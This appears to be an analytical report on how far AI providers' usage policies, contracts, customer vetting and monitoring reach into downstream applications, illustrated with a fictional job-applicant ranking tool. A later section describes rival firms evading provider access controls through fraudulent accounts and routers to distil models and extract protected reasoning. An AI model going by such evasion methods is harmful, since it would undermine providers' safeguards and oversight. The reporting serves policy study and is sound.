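# How far AI providers' usage policies and enforcement reach into their customers' applications

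## The parties between a model and the person it affects

General-purpose AI models, which researchers often call foundation models, learn from broad data and can do many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few dozen other companies train them. Many of these companies sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. A bank or a clinic can use an API to build a model into its own product without training one, and the company that trained the model may never learn what the product is for.

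A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, lists the uses a provider forbids or allows only under certain conditions. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. A developer makes its policy binding by writing it into the terms of service or the model's licence, and it can punish a breach by limiting the number of queries a user may send or by banning the account. Klyman also found that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable and rarely disclose how they enforce their rules. Several other organisations usually stand between the developer and the person a forbidden use would hurt, and how far the rules reach depends on them.

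### Who stands where

Researchers call the network of organisations behind AI products the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one organisation as upstream of another, and the other as downstream, if the first provides inputs that materially enable the second's AI work. Starting from 36 model providers, the researchers searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations, not counting private deals. They describe the supply chain as a network rather than a straight line because one firm often holds several positions. OpenAI, for example, does research, sells access to its models and runs its own chatbot.

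Five roles matter for usage policies. The model provider trains the model and offers access to it, or releases its trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download. The deployer builds the model into its own product or decision process. The end user operates that product. The affected person is described by the output or subject to a decision it informs, and may never use the product. A cloud platform, a reseller, or a router that passes each request to one of several models often acts as an intermediary between the provider and the deployer.

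Other sources divide the parties slightly differently. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists six roles, including intermediaries as a separate category. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), in its checklist for openly released models, separates the services that host models from the firms that fine-tune them (train them further for a particular purpose) and from application developers. It also names a primary actor for each safety measure. Model providers get the general tasks, such as filtering training data and testing for misuse. Firms that adapt the model or build the application get the measures for a specific use, such as restricting one application's outputs. That division is sensible because the builder knows what the application does. It also means that the company that writes the usage policy is often not the one best placed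 to make a given use safe.

### One request, end to end

Suppose a small firm sells employers a tool for ranking job applicants and buys access to a model through a cloud platform. An employer advertises for a warehouse manager and receives 400 applications. For each one, the firm's software assembles a prompt containing the firm's standing instructions, the job description, the applicant's CV, and a request for a score from 0 to 100 with a sentence of explanation. The cloud platform runs the model on the prompt and returns the answer. The software then stores the 400 scores, sorts them and shows a recruiter the list. The model scores each application separately, so the ranking exists only in the firm's database.

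Real products come close to this. The interviewing platform HireVue builds its technology on another company's language model, according to Money Talks News' *It's a 'Paradox'*, a 2026 USA TODAY report. Talenteria, a recruitment platform, says on its website that it uses ChatGPT for tasks including initial screening.

The model provider made its main decisions, what to train the model to refuse and what to forbid in the usage policy, long before any of the 400 requests. It may know nothing about the requests themselves. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several providers. According to its *Data protection* documentation, AWS copies each provider's software into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider sees no logs, prompts or answers. This can vary by model. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference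 Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers of two Anthropic models had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. AWS has since marked that data-sharing mode as legacy.

The cloud platform knows whose account it is billing and can read the prompts if it retains traffic. Some providers require human review as a condition of access to their models, and AWS's *Data retention* documentation describes a mode in which AWS staff do the review and pass nothing to the provider. When its automated checks flag a possible violation, AWS may ask the customer about its use and its compliance with the model provider's policy, and may suspend a customer who does not answer, according to AWS's *Abuse detection* page. So in the example, the platform may be the only upstream party able to apply the provider's rule.

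The deployer, the firm in the middle, makes most of the choices that shape the ranking. It writes the instructions, picks the scale, and decides whether the recruiter sees a number, a colour or the word "reject". It could also fine-tune the model, for example on the CVs of people the employer has hired before. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, warns that such modifications can create or amplify risks and so make rules on the original developer ineffective. The deployer knows who its customers are and holds all the scores, but it knows whether the recruiter opened applicant 312's file only if its software records that.

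It also may not know everything that shaped the scores. *Position is Power*, a 2025 paper on hidden instructions to models, says that each organisation in a supply chain can add its own prompts, often without the others knowing. In its example, a model starts to show bias against a demographic group, and an organisation cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one or the combination. Updates pose a similar problem, because a flaw in a new version of the model can pass down to every product that depends on it. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) attributes failures of this kind to poor or absent communication between organisations.

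The recruiter, who is the end user, decides whom to interview but sees very little of how candidates are scored. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) tested two recruitment platforms, one of them Talenteria, by having ten identical candidates each apply to one of ten identical job listings. The identical CVs received different scores, and on Talenteria the gaps were large enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. A recruiter looking at a single listing would have had no reason to suspect the inconsistency.

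The applicant knows that she sent a CV and got a rejection. She has no contract with the model provider and probably cannot name it. Many applicants do not know that employers use AI software, and experts say this is one reason lawsuits are scarce, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*, a Reuters report in French translation.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the parties dispute who makes the hiring decisions. Job applicants accuse Workday, whose software helps employers manage applications, of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop them from suing as a group. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argued that each employer switches on and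 configures the features. The court has not ruled on that argument, and a hearing is due in March 2027. If the argument succeeds for a vendor that deals directly with employers, a model provider two contracts further up could make it more forcefully.

Closer cooperation would not remove all of this ignorance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the firm using a system may not know its risks. Suppliers withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. Some suppliers do not realise that they have created a risk. And some risks arise only from how the system's parts interact, so nobody can observe them until the system is in use.

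### Misuse and context-specific harm

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model for a harmful purpose, such as fraud or writing malware. Context-specific harm requires no bad intent. It arises from where and how someone uses an output, and is often impossible to recognise from the output alone.

If someone asks a model for a program that encrypts every file on a victim's computer, deletes the backups and displays a ransom demand, a reviewer who sees only that request has most of the information needed to judge it. A security team might conceivably want the same program for a test, but the wording alone is suspicious, and a provider can train the model to refuse the request or set a filter to catch it.

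Suppose two employers use the ranking tool on the same 400 applications. The first reads all of them and uses the scores to decide which to read first. The second rejects everyone below the top 50 without reading their applications. The prompts and scores are the same in both cases, so the employers differ only in what they do after the model has answered. If the model marks down people with a gap in their work history, a recruiter at the first employer can still notice a good candidate ranked 212th and call her in, while the second employer will reject her unread.

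The boundary is less clear than this pair suggests, because a good deal of misuse is also invisible in the text. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use the example of a phishing email that lures the reader to a malicious page. The email might mention an urgent deadline and include a link, as ordinary emails do, and the model never receives the page behind the link. To refuse to write phishing emails, it would have to refuse to write ordinary ones too. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives the example of altering a photograph of a person, which someone might do with that person's consent for an art piece, or without it to harass them. Other content is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Narayanan and Kapoor name AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and they agree that models should refuse to produce it. A reply to their essay, *AI safety is sometimes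 a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket title, because some safety measures work best inside the model and others in the surrounding system or at the point of use.

For a provider, whether a customer means harm matters less than where the evidence of harm is. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that judging a whole account is much easier than judging one query, since an account may have sent hundreds of queries and an analyst can sometimes tie them to an actual attack. Reviewing the whole account helps a great deal with phishing but less with the ranking tool. Someone who read all 400 prompts would learn that the firm scores job applicants, but not whether the employer reads the files.

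Discrimination is even harder for a model provider to detect. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The vendor's models scored applicants on online games and marked each one "recommend" or "do not recommend". Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by US regulators, a process deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the vendor recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When positions were tested individually, 10.6% of those with enough data failed for Black applicants. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, explains in *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic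 Rejection* (2026) that a tool can look fair on average if it often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

These were purpose-built models rather than a general-purpose one, so the rates do not carry over to the fictional firm, but the difficulty of detecting such a pattern does. An observer needs the scores grouped by position and the race of the applicants, which about 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data had not reported. The observer also needs to know what the employers did with the scores. Some pymetrics clients received two categories, others three colours or five tiers. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection because positions received an average of 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read them all.

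### The instruments, and what to ask of them

Model providers have six instruments for governing what happens downstream.

- Policy text: the forbidden uses, and the high-risk use requirements, which are conditions such as human review that a provider attaches to permitted but sensitive uses.
- Contract: the agreement that makes the policy binding. It may include a flow-down clause, which obliges a customer to impose the provider's rules on its own customers. In the example, the ranking firm would have to bind the employers.
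- Vetting: checks on a customer's identity or purpose before the provider grants access.
- Monitoring: automated or human review of the traffic.
- Sanctions: anything from a warning to the closure of an account.
- Public reports: above all disruption reports, in which a provider describes misuse that it detected and stopped.

Each instrument can be judged by whether it addresses the harm, whether the provider can know that the harm is happening, and whether the provider will act on what it knows. An instrument can do well on one test and badly on another. A policy that requires a person to review every rejection addresses the second employer's conduct exactly, but a provider that sees only prompts and scores cannot tell whether anyone complied. Monitoring quickly produces evidence of malware, but it does not flag a CV with a score of 61. A provider that did learn about the unread rejections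 would face an awkward choice, since its contract is with the ranking firm or the cloud platform, and closing the firm's account would also take the tool away from the employer who reads every file.

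## Who is bound, and what the law adds

The ranking firm comes under a usage policy when it opens an API account. If it buys from Anthropic, it accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a contract that also covers fees, confidentiality and liability. Under one clause, "Customer and its Users may only use the Services in compliance with these Terms", and those terms include the usage policy, which Anthropic keeps on a separate web page. This incorporation by reference lets Anthropic rewrite the policy with 30 days' notice, without customers having to sign again.

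OpenAI uses the same technique in its services agreement, but the terms of the May 2025 version could weaken the policy for large customers. When the contract documents conflict, the order form prevails and the usage policies rank last, so a customer with enough bargaining power could negotiate an exception. A customer that signs an order form also stays mostly under the policies in force on that date until it renews or orders again. Under those terms, most of OpenAI's November 2026 policy changes would not bind a company that had signed a one-year order in September until the following autumn. OpenAI has since replaced the May 2025 version with one dated January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The April 2026 edition for US government customers keeps the same ranking of documents.

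### Answering for other people

The employers and recruiters who use the ranking tool usually have no contract with the model provider and so are not bound by its terms. Providers therefore make the firm responsible for them. OpenAI's customer promises that it "will not, and will not permit End Users to" use the service in breach of the law or of OpenAI's policies. Under the enterprise terms of xAI (2025), which develops the Grok models, letting a customer serve end users "does not create any direct contractual relationship between xAI and the End-Users", and the customer remains responsible for each of them.

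Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires all customers to include a flow-down clause in their contracts with users. Both require that users comply, but let customers decide how to ensure it. Anthropic (2024) previously required customers who reached its models through Google's cloud only to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their users complied. The current commercial terms contain no such standard, and Anthropic may suspend a customer if any of its users breaks the rules, however careful the customer has been.

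A few terms impose stricter duties. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require a customer that creates synthetic voices from text prompts to disclose that the speech is AI-generated, and the customer "must require End Users to comply" with the same rules. This is a true flow-down clause, and it covers a harm that a listener could notice without knowing the business that produced the voice.

Hiring is harder because only the employer can carry out the review that Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires. When a model is used for "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates", a qualified person with the authority to change its recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it, and the applicant must learn that AI was involved. Anthropic applies the policy to everyone who submits inputs to its models, including the end users of other companies' products. The firm that sells the ranking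 tool can put a reminder on the recruiter's screen or refuse to sell to employers who will not promise to read the applications. If it does neither, an employer that rejects everyone below the top 50 without reading their applications breaks a rule that it never accepted and may never have seen.

Some software companies handle this by linking to Anthropic's terms in their own contracts. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts*, an entry in a database of contract language, records a clause from three software agreements in which the buyer agrees "to be bound by the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. Three contracts show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. The buyer accepts a long document written for API customers and must follow another link to find the rule about reviewing job applications. The software company would also have to enforce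 the clause against its own paying customer.

### Cloud platforms as carriers

When the firm buys through a cloud platform, it may still have a contract with the model provider. On Amazon Bedrock, this depends on the model. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic itself sells the Anthropic models there, and anyone who uses them thereby accepts Anthropic's commercial terms, which AWS reproduces in a version from August 2025. So the ranking firm has a contract with Anthropic even though, as AWS describes the service, the firm's prompts normally never reach Anthropic.

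Alibaba trained the Qwen models, but AWS sells them on Bedrock, and the customer accepts AWS's terms together with the licences Alibaba attached to the published weights. Two employers could use near-identical ranking tools on the same cloud, even though one tool's maker has a contract with the company that trained its model and the other maker has only a licence.

AWS adds its own responsible AI policy (AWS, 2025), which also covers other companies' models. Customers may not "use, or facilitate or allow others to use" them for purposes such as intentional deception or unlawful tracking. The ranking firm therefore has two sets of rules to follow and two possible enforcers. AWS's terms give it the stronger powers. Under the service terms for all its customers (AWS, 2026), it can ask for materials to verify compliance, "including copies of any client-side applications", meaning the software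 that runs on the user's own device. If content on its systems breaks the law or a material term, and the customer does not remove it within two business days of a notice, AWS can remove it or, failing that, suspend the service. Anthropic's terms require customers to answer reasonable requests about their identity and their use of the service, but give it no right to inspect the product.

A policy passed on through another company can also go out of date. Databricks, a data platform, keeps in its documentation a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) printed from OpenAI's website in November 2025. OpenAI replaced that text a year later, so a developer who reads only the copy will miss the newer rules.

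### Why routers need approval and applications do not

Some intermediaries, such as model routers, sell little besides access to models. To the provider, a router's thousands of users may look like one customer. Someone OpenAI has banned could return through a router, and a rival that wanted to train its own model on OpenAI's outputs could hide its queries among those of other users.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require any service that "enables third parties to directly access OpenAI models" to obtain OpenAI's review and approval beforehand. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI named routers and gateways as examples and aims to keep safeguards consistent wherever people access its models. Approved intermediaries must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, examine suspected misuse, address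 concerns and keep their enforcement consistent. In effect, OpenAI hands part of its monitoring to companies that can tell one customer from another.

Anthropic had already reached a similar position in a different way. Its terms forbid resale "except as expressly approved by Anthropic", and its usage policy forbids passing on access through unauthorised means, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions.

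OpenAI's approval rule does not apply to a company "solely because an application integrates OpenAI models to power its features or functionality", probably because an application limits what its users can do with the model. The ranking firm writes the prompts, so a recruiter who presses "score" cannot make the tool produce malware. The number of applications is probably another reason. OpenAI used to review applications, but in November 2022 it dropped even the requirement to register them and turned to monitoring for violations.

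This reasoning works for misuse but not for context-specific harm, because the narrowing that makes the ranking tool useless to a hacker also makes it a hiring tool. Under the rule, OpenAI learns which companies pass on its models, but not which companies use them to score job applicants. A deployer that buys directly needs no approval. If it buys through an approved router, the router has promised only to look for misuse. EconoTimes notes that exempt applications must still follow the rest of the policy, including the ban on automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. However, nobody checks in advance whether they comply.

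The boundary is also unclear because the policy does not define "directly". A product that is mainly an open chat window integrates a model but comes close to selling raw access to it.

OpenAI takes much wider powers over applications that run inside ChatGPT. Its terms for their developers let it review or test an app at any time, and refuse or remove it. Like products built on the API, these apps belong to outside companies, but they reach users through OpenAI's own product and under its name. A provider can evidently claim a right to inspect its customers' applications when it wants one, but OpenAI has not done so for products built on the API.

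### What a breach costs, and whom

The provider's quickest remedy is suspension. Anthropic may suspend any part of the service if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. It promises to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, if it can be fixed. Terminating the contract for a material breach takes 30 days' notice, during which the customer can fix the breach. Anthropic can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason or proving a violation.

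Only one of these remedies can single out an end user. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI can ask a customer to suspend an end user's account, and can suspend it itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. That suits a company whose staff each have an OpenAI login. Recruiters who use the ranking tool normally have accounts with the ranking firm and not with OpenAI, so to cut off the careless employer's access, OpenAI has to persuade the firm to do it or act against the firm itself.

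The contracts also settle who pays if somebody sues. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages. Anthropic's customers must defend it against third-party claims that relate to their inputs or to use that violates the usage policy. OpenAI's indemnity in the 2025 agreement is broader and covers any third-party claim related to the customer's application, even if the customer broke no rule. If a rejected applicant sued OpenAI over the ranking tool, the ranking firm would have to pay for OpenAI's defence. Both companies cap each side's liability at 12 months of fees, but the cap does not apply to indemnities. A small software company could still go bankrupt before it had covered a large discrimination verdict.

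Both providers, in turn, defend customers against claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property. OpenAI withdraws its cover for infringing outputs if the customer or its end users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. This penalizes customers for bypassing those features without requiring OpenAI to monitor them, because OpenAI only has to check when a customer asks to be defended. It gives customers no incentive to prevent discrimination, however, because the cover never included discrimination claims.

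Customers can also negotiate the remedies away. The General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, approved a government edition of the OpenAI agreement in April 2026. The duty to keep end users within the policies is unchanged from the 2025 agreement, word for word. The customer's indemnity is gone, but that may have little to do with bargaining power, since federal law generally prevents agencies from signing open-ended indemnities. The change to suspension is better evidence of bargaining power. OpenAI may suspend an agency when the law requires it or to deal with a "Security Emergency", but no longer just for breaking the usage policy. In the 2025 agreement, a security emergency includes any use that creates a credible risk of harm, so OpenAI may have more room to suspend than the phrase suggests. Even so, its ordinary remedy for a breach is weaker against agencies,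 which might use a model on benefit claims or immigration files.

### The applicant has no contract

The job applicant signed none of these documents, but the law sometimes lets an outsider enforce a contract that other people made for her benefit. California law governs both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with customers outside Europe, and the state's leading case is close to hers. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), an employee sued the payroll company her employer had hired, alleging that it had got her wages wrong. The California Supreme Court asked whether she would in fact have benefited from the contract, whether a motivating purpose of the parties was to benefit her, and whether letting her sue would fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. It held that she could not sue, because the employer had hired the payroll company to make its own work cheaper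 and easier, and the benefit to employees was incidental.

An employer buys a ranking tool to make recruitment cheaper and easier, so the applicant starts from the same weak position. OpenAI's 2025 agreement weakens it further with a clause denying that any third party gains a "right or cause of action" from the contract. Anthropic's terms contain no equivalent, and its usage policy gives the applicant an argument that the payroll employee lacked. Anthropic writes that its requirements for high-risk uses "are meant to protect individuals", which a lawyer could quote as evidence of a motivating purpose.

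But even if a court accepted her as a beneficiary, she would have a claim only against the ranking firm, for breaking its promise to Anthropic to follow the policy. She would have none against Anthropic, whose terms allow it to warn, suspend or terminate but do not promise anyone that it will enforce the policy. For customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, Irish law governs both companies' contracts, and it still largely follows the rule that only the parties to a contract can sue on it.

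Her realistic claims lie outside contract law. She can accuse the employer of discrimination, and in *Mobley v. Workday* applicants are trying to bring that kind of claim against the software vendor. Against a model provider she would probably have to argue negligence, and the California court rejected the payroll employee's negligence claim too. The usage policy could help either side. A provider that lists hiring among its high-risk uses can hardly deny that it foresaw the danger, but it can also say that it warned its customers and told them what to do.

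She could complain to the provider, since both companies accept reports of misuse or harmful outputs, but she would need to know whose model scored her. Anthropic requires customers to disclose that they use AI, but says they "do not need to identify Anthropic, Claude, or the model used".

### Statutes that refer to usage policies

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models, can ask to see. They must also give information to businesses that build the models into their own systems. Under Annexes XI and XII, both the documentation and the information must include the acceptable use policies that apply to the model. These duties took effect in August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine providers for breaches.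 Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 53 requires the provider to disclose its policy, but does not specify what the policy must forbid or require the provider to enforce it against customers. Enforcement is also the part about which least is known. *The Role of Acceptable Use Policies in AI*, a summary by the Irish law firm William Fry, cites Klyman's finding that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave reasons when they enforced them.

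Another provision gives the wording of a policy more weight. Under the Act, the ranking firm counts as the provider of a high-risk system because it sells a hiring tool under its own name, and the employer counts as a deployer. But an employer might instead have a recruiter paste CVs into a general-purpose chatbot. William Fry notes that someone who changes a system's intended use in this way, so that it becomes high-risk, may become its provider, with all the obligations that follow. Article 25 then requires the chatbot's original provider to cooperate and to supply the information and technical access the employer needs to comply. However, an original provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one does not have to hand over the documentation.

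This favors providers that ban a use outright over those that allow it with conditions. Anthropic allows AI in hiring if a qualified person reviews the results, and OpenAI forbids automating such decisions without human review, which implies that they are acceptable with it. Either company would find it hard to argue that it had clearly ruled out high-risk use in recruitment. Their argument would be stronger where the ban is absolute, as with Anthropic's prohibition on making or suggesting decisions in criminal justice. So a provider that allows a sensitive use under conditions may owe more help than one that forbids it and never checks. The person being judged by the system is worse off under the unenforced ban, because the employer still has the chatbot but has lost its claim to the documentation.

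The ban does not release a provider from all its duties. The exception concerns finished systems, so a company that builds a hiring tool on a model through an API is still entitled to the information under Article 53. Article 25 also requires a firm that sells a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and assistance they will provide. The start date for the high-risk rules has been less stable than the one for models. The Act originally set August 2026 for uses such as hiring, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027.

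Like Article 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure. Developers of the most heavily trained models must publish each new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI went further by making a policy a condition of an exemption. As passed, it excluded chatbots that answer consumers' questions from the high-risk category if they were subject to an accepted use policy that prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. It did not require the policy to be enforced. The exclusion did not apply if the chatbot was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan, so it would not have covered the recruiter with the pasted CVs. In 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, the legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026.

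These provisions mostly move responsibility away from the model provider or leave it where it was. None of them gives the provider a new power over a customer or obliges it to use the powers it has. Other statutes regulate the use itself. Illinois prohibits therapy through AI unless a licensed professional delivers it, and Nevada and Utah have adopted their own bans or strict rules, according to *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Donelson. The firm says these laws align closely with OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. The laws bind a company that offers a therapy chatbot regardless of its contract with the model provider.

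Laws also strengthen the provider's contract with its customer, because Anthropic and OpenAI both require customers to obey applicable law. Once Illinois bans a practice, a customer who continues it there also gives the provider grounds for suspension, even if the usage policy has not changed.

Providers sometimes extend a law beyond its territory through their usage policies. The AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI's usage policy contains almost the same ban and exception, and applies to customers everywhere. A call centre in Ohio that used an OpenAI model to detect which of its staff sounded resentful would break its contract with OpenAI, even if it had no dealings with Europe. No European regulator could act against it, and OpenAI could enforce the ban only if it learned of the use.

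## Vetting customers before they get access

A provider could learn of such a use by asking about it before granting access. When OpenAI first offered its API to a limited group of customers in 2020, it required each proposed application to pass a "production review" before going live. Reviewers considered whether OpenAI supported the use, how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and what the developer planned to do about misuse. No other large provider has come closer to approving its customers' applications one by one.

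### Two years of app review

OpenAI required developers to get approval before their applications went live. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a handbook for developers, an application counted as live once more than five people received its outputs, even if they all worked for the developer's own company. OpenAI could revoke the API key of anyone who launched without approval and permanently block their account. In November 2021 it abolished the waiting list for new developers (OpenAI 2021), so anyone in a supported country could sign up and experiment, but it still reviewed applications before launch.

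OpenAI's pre-launch review form, since retired, covered the application's main purpose, intended customers, output length limits and safety measures, such as content filters, human review and the handling of personal data. The developer also had to record a video of up to two minutes for each feature, showing several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. OpenAI typically answered within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or "in some cases a turndown". One developer asked on OpenAI's forum, in *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples*, how much detail to give and was told that the review was mainly about the product's safety and that a high-level summary should be fine. Reviewers therefore worked largely from the developer's own description and demonstration.

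OpenAI could write rules about kinds of application because someone reviewed each one. The changelog of its usage policies shows that in February 2021 it clarified that developers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. Two weeks later it added detailed case-by-case requirements, and by June 2022 it had sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements. The rule on tweets would have been hard to enforce from traffic alone, because a request for two cheerful lines about a new coffee could come from a tweet generator or from software that prints a café's menu.

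Jason Rohrer lost his access to OpenAI's models in 2021. His service, Project December, let users build their own chatbots, and it became widely known when the *San Francisco Chronicle* wrote about a man who had used it to imitate his dead fiancée. Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Futurism reports that, days after the article appeared, OpenAI raised concerns that people could make the chatbots racist or overtly sexual. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, OpenAI told Rohrer to stop users from customising chatbots, filter sensitive topics, and install a tool to monitor conversations for toxic language. He refused, and OpenAI began to cut him off. These conditions would have changed the product's design, which a usage policy rarely does. But the service was already running when OpenAI objected, so the case is better evidence of what a reviewer could demand than of which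 problems a review would catch.

On 25 October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval. They still had to register, but registration now required only a description of about two sentences, a recording of less than two minutes, and the developer's confirmation that the product complied with the policy and sent OpenAI an identifier for each end user. OpenAI dropped the registration requirement on 9 November. In its changelog, OpenAI described the October change as part of a move to an "outcomes-based approach". In February 2023 it merged its rules on use cases with its rules on content.

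The press reported the change late. TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* covered it in March 2023 and cited an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company made the change because it had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps" and had become much better at monitoring. TechCrunch added that automation would reduce the review staff's workload and let OpenAI take on more developers at a time when it was under pressure to turn a profit.

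The approval rate is weak evidence that the review was unnecessary. Developers had to confirm on the form that they had read OpenAI's guidelines, so anyone with an idea the guidelines prohibited had reason to change or drop it before applying. Better monitoring is a stronger reason to think the review was unnecessary, at least for misuse that can be detected in the traffic.

### Checks on who the customer is

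OpenAI brought back checks before access, starting with identity. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, reported that organisations would need someone's government-issued ID to use certain future models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the current procedure, in which a customer may have to complete business verification, identity verification or both. For business verification, a company submits its legal name, its address, official documents and, on request, a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the company for compliance and risk. For identity verification, a person submits an original, physical government ID from a supported country and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

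OpenAI decides who passes. A customer that passes can use the product or model that prompted the check, and one that fails keeps the access it already has. OpenAI asks businesses about their "activities or intended use", and the ranking firm could truthfully answer that it makes recruitment software. But the procedure includes no later step for comparing the stated use with the actual one.

Providers also refuse customers by location, and evasion of these restrictions is the easiest to see. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaching its regional restrictions by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The aim was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Just Security, OpenAI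 told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its own restrictions through third-party routers that disguised where requests came from.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a July 2026 campaign that is the most detailed test of the company's account screening so far. The operators wanted the models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. OpenAI withholds this record partly because a rival could use it to copy the model's abilities. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. OpenAI then found related activity across a group of more than 15,000 users, and says it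 had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July.

The campaign averaged about four requests per user over the two peak days, few enough that no single account would have stood out by volume. OpenAI reported finding it through a pattern shared by thousands of accounts, which checking applicants one at a time cannot reveal. It banned or restricted fraudulent accounts and strengthened its sign-up controls, which suggests the old controls had let too many through.

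Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and that OpenAI gave no success rate. OpenAI attributes a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but does not know whether everyone involved belonged to one operation. OpenAI offered no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more for security reasons, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

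Who ran the accounts matters little for judging the screening, since they got in either way. How many of the 15,000 users had shown an ID matters more, but the published counts do not separate them. If all had, the operators would have needed about 15,000 different people's documents, so the campaign probably reflects worse on ordinary sign-up than on identity verification. However, Johnson cites security experts who say that Chinese companies buy accounts by the thousand on black and grey markets, and an account verified by its original owner would presumably stay verified after the sale.

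The problem has also continued after the first crackdowns. Tom's Hardware reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described a ten-day period in which Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. A provider could have few stronger commercial reasons to keep a customer out than to stop a rival from copying its models, yet determined rivals still got in.

### Checks on what the customer wants to do

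OpenAI examines purpose much more closely in cybersecurity. Through its Daybreak programme, it relaxes some of its models' refusals for customers who defend computer systems or test them with permission. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, their cybersecurity skills and the work they want to do. It then considers their identity, the risk, the intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

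The programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved customers fewer refusals on several general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware or reviewing code for weaknesses. Daybreak Red, which is open only to organisations, adds specialised models and allows authorised attack testing. Customers need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most advanced of those models. An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* recommends that most companies start with Blue.

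Controls continue after approval. An administrator has to switch Daybreak on for particular users or projects, and OpenAI can still block or reroute a request that looks like an attack. A project that uses GPT-6 Cyber must send its requests from approved network addresses. If the project also has zero data retention, meaning OpenAI stores no prompts or outputs after processing them, it must set up additional safety processing. OpenAI can therefore check, at least in part, whether approved customers do what they said they would do.

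Daybreak customers may not resell their access or build it into anything that outsiders use. OpenAI therefore learns far more from vetting them, because the organisation it approves is also the one that uses the model. A hiring tool cannot work this way, because the firm that ranks applicants exists to sell the tool to employers.

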